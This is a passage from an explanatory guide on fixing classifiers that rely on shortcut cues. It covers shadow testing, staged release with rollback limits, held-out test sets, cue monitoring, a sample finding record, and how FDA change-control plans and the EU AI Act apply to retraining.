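Alavi found a related loss of accuracy on images where the animal was hard to recognise. Removing the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where the linear theory had predicted no change, because the model had needed the cues to classify some of those images correctly. The limit on newly wrong cases should allow for such losses.

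### Running both models and releasing in stages

Before release, the new model can run beside the old one as a shadow model, which receives the same inputs but whose predictions are recorded without being shown to anyone. With two classes, one model is right and the other wrong exactly where they disagree, so the team can compare them by labelling only those cases. In the example of 550 corrected errors and 402 new ones, the team would label 952 cases instead of 10,000.

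Whoever labels the disagreements shouldn't see either prediction. If the label is a diagnosis by a doctor who saw the old model's output, the comparison will favour the old model. For a lender, selective labels also leave out applicants the old model rejected and the new one would accept.

Shadow running doesn't show how people will respond to the new predictions, so the team should then release the model to a small share of cases. The first stage should include a site with conflicting cases. If there are 10,000 cases a month and 8% are conflicting, a 5% release yields about 40 conflicting cases a month. Collecting 200 would take five months, compared with one month at a 25% release.

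Forty cases are still enough to catch a failed repair. If the old model is wrong on 40% of conflicting cases and the new one should be wrong on 10%, the team can agree to go back to the old model if the new one makes ten or more errors. A model that works as intended has about a 0.5% chance of reaching that limit, and a model no better than the old one has a 98% chance. The team might also agree to go back if the new model makes a serious error of a new kind, exceeds the agreed maximum error rate in any group, or shows an unexplained change in its share of positive predictions at one site.

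Rolling back to the old model also restores its shortcut, so the team should keep the old weights, threshold and preprocessing together with any temporary restrictions that applied before the repair.

### Carrying the finding into development

The labelled conflicting cases should become a permanent test set that every later version has to pass. Developers should never train on this set, and they should hold part of it back until a final check, because repeatedly using the same cases to choose between models indirectly fits the models to those cases. They should add new cases when equipment or practice changes.

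If the test set includes edited images, someone should inspect a sample to check that the edits didn't change the true class. These mistakes are even more damaging in training data. In one of Alavi's tests, 5% of the edited bird images contained a different bird but kept the old label, and worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the repair covered only the background.

The finding should also change how the team collects or labels data. For the marker, the team might require each hospital to supply films with and without disease from the same machines, and record the marker's presence in a separate field. Labellers could work from films with the marker covered. The model's documentation should name the cue, the groups with the highest error rates and any uses that the tests don't support.

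Finally, the team needs a monitor for this particular cue, in addition to general drift alarms. It should track two numbers:

- the share of inputs with the cue
- the link between cue and label, measured as P(disease | marker) − P(disease | no marker)

In the invented radiograph data, the marker appears in 50% of training films, and its link to disease is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. At the hospital where the marker is common but unrelated to disease, it also appears in 50% of films, but the link is 0. Measuring the link requires labels, but about 50 films with the marker and 50 without are enough to detect a change that large. The team can also use the link to check new data before retraining.

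### A one-page record of a finding

The example entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model, version, date and owner | Chest film classifier 2.3; 4 March; imaging team |
| Cue, defined from the input alone | A bright letter or token in any corner of the film |
| Class it supports | Disease |
| Why it is illegitimate, and who decided | Depends on the machine, not the lungs; head of radiology |
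| How the team found it | Integrated gradients on 60 false positives and 60 matched correct predictions; training films as baseline |
| Test and control | Marker turned 130 of 200 films positive; blank patch turned 6 |
| Cases affected | 8% of production cases conflict; 40% error rate on them |
| Other explanations considered | Contrast of portable scanners; not supported by films matched for scanner |
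| Decision and reason | Retrain; pays for itself in four months |
| Temporary measures | Radiologist reads every positive film with a marker |
| Acceptance results | 7 of 200 flips; 52 errors in 500 in the worst group; 88 of 2,000 cases newly wrong |
| Accuracy lost elsewhere | Error rate on ordinary cases up from 5% to 6% |
| Changes to data, tests and monitoring | Marker field added; 2,000 films in the permanent test set; monthly check of the marker's link to disease |
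| Conditions for reopening | New scanner or site, or a link above 0.3 in new training data |

### Retraining under FDA and EU rules

In regulated uses, the law may require another review before the team releases a repaired model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan with the original marketing submission, and the maker can then release each change the plan describes without another submission.

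A maker can't list a shortcut it hasn't found, but it can plan for the kind of retraining that would remove one. For example, the plan could cover retraining on films from additional hospitals, with the same inputs and intended use, subject to fixed limits on the flip rate and on errors in each group. A repair outside the plan may need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers such repairs, along with labelling and quality system obligations. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the December 2024 version had already added a section on version control.

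The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. It requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain should therefore describe the retraining and its tests in the initial assessment. The Act also requires post-market monitoring, with a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Error rates on conflicting cases and the monitor for the cue would fit into that plan.

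Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

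High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation doesn't clarify what counts as substantial. A lender that repairs an older credit model in 2028 would have to judge whether the repair brings the model under the requirements. Replacing the last layer seems less likely to do so than changing the inputs and architecture. This uncertainty gives providers a reason to complete known repairs before the deadline, and could discourage some from making them afterwards.
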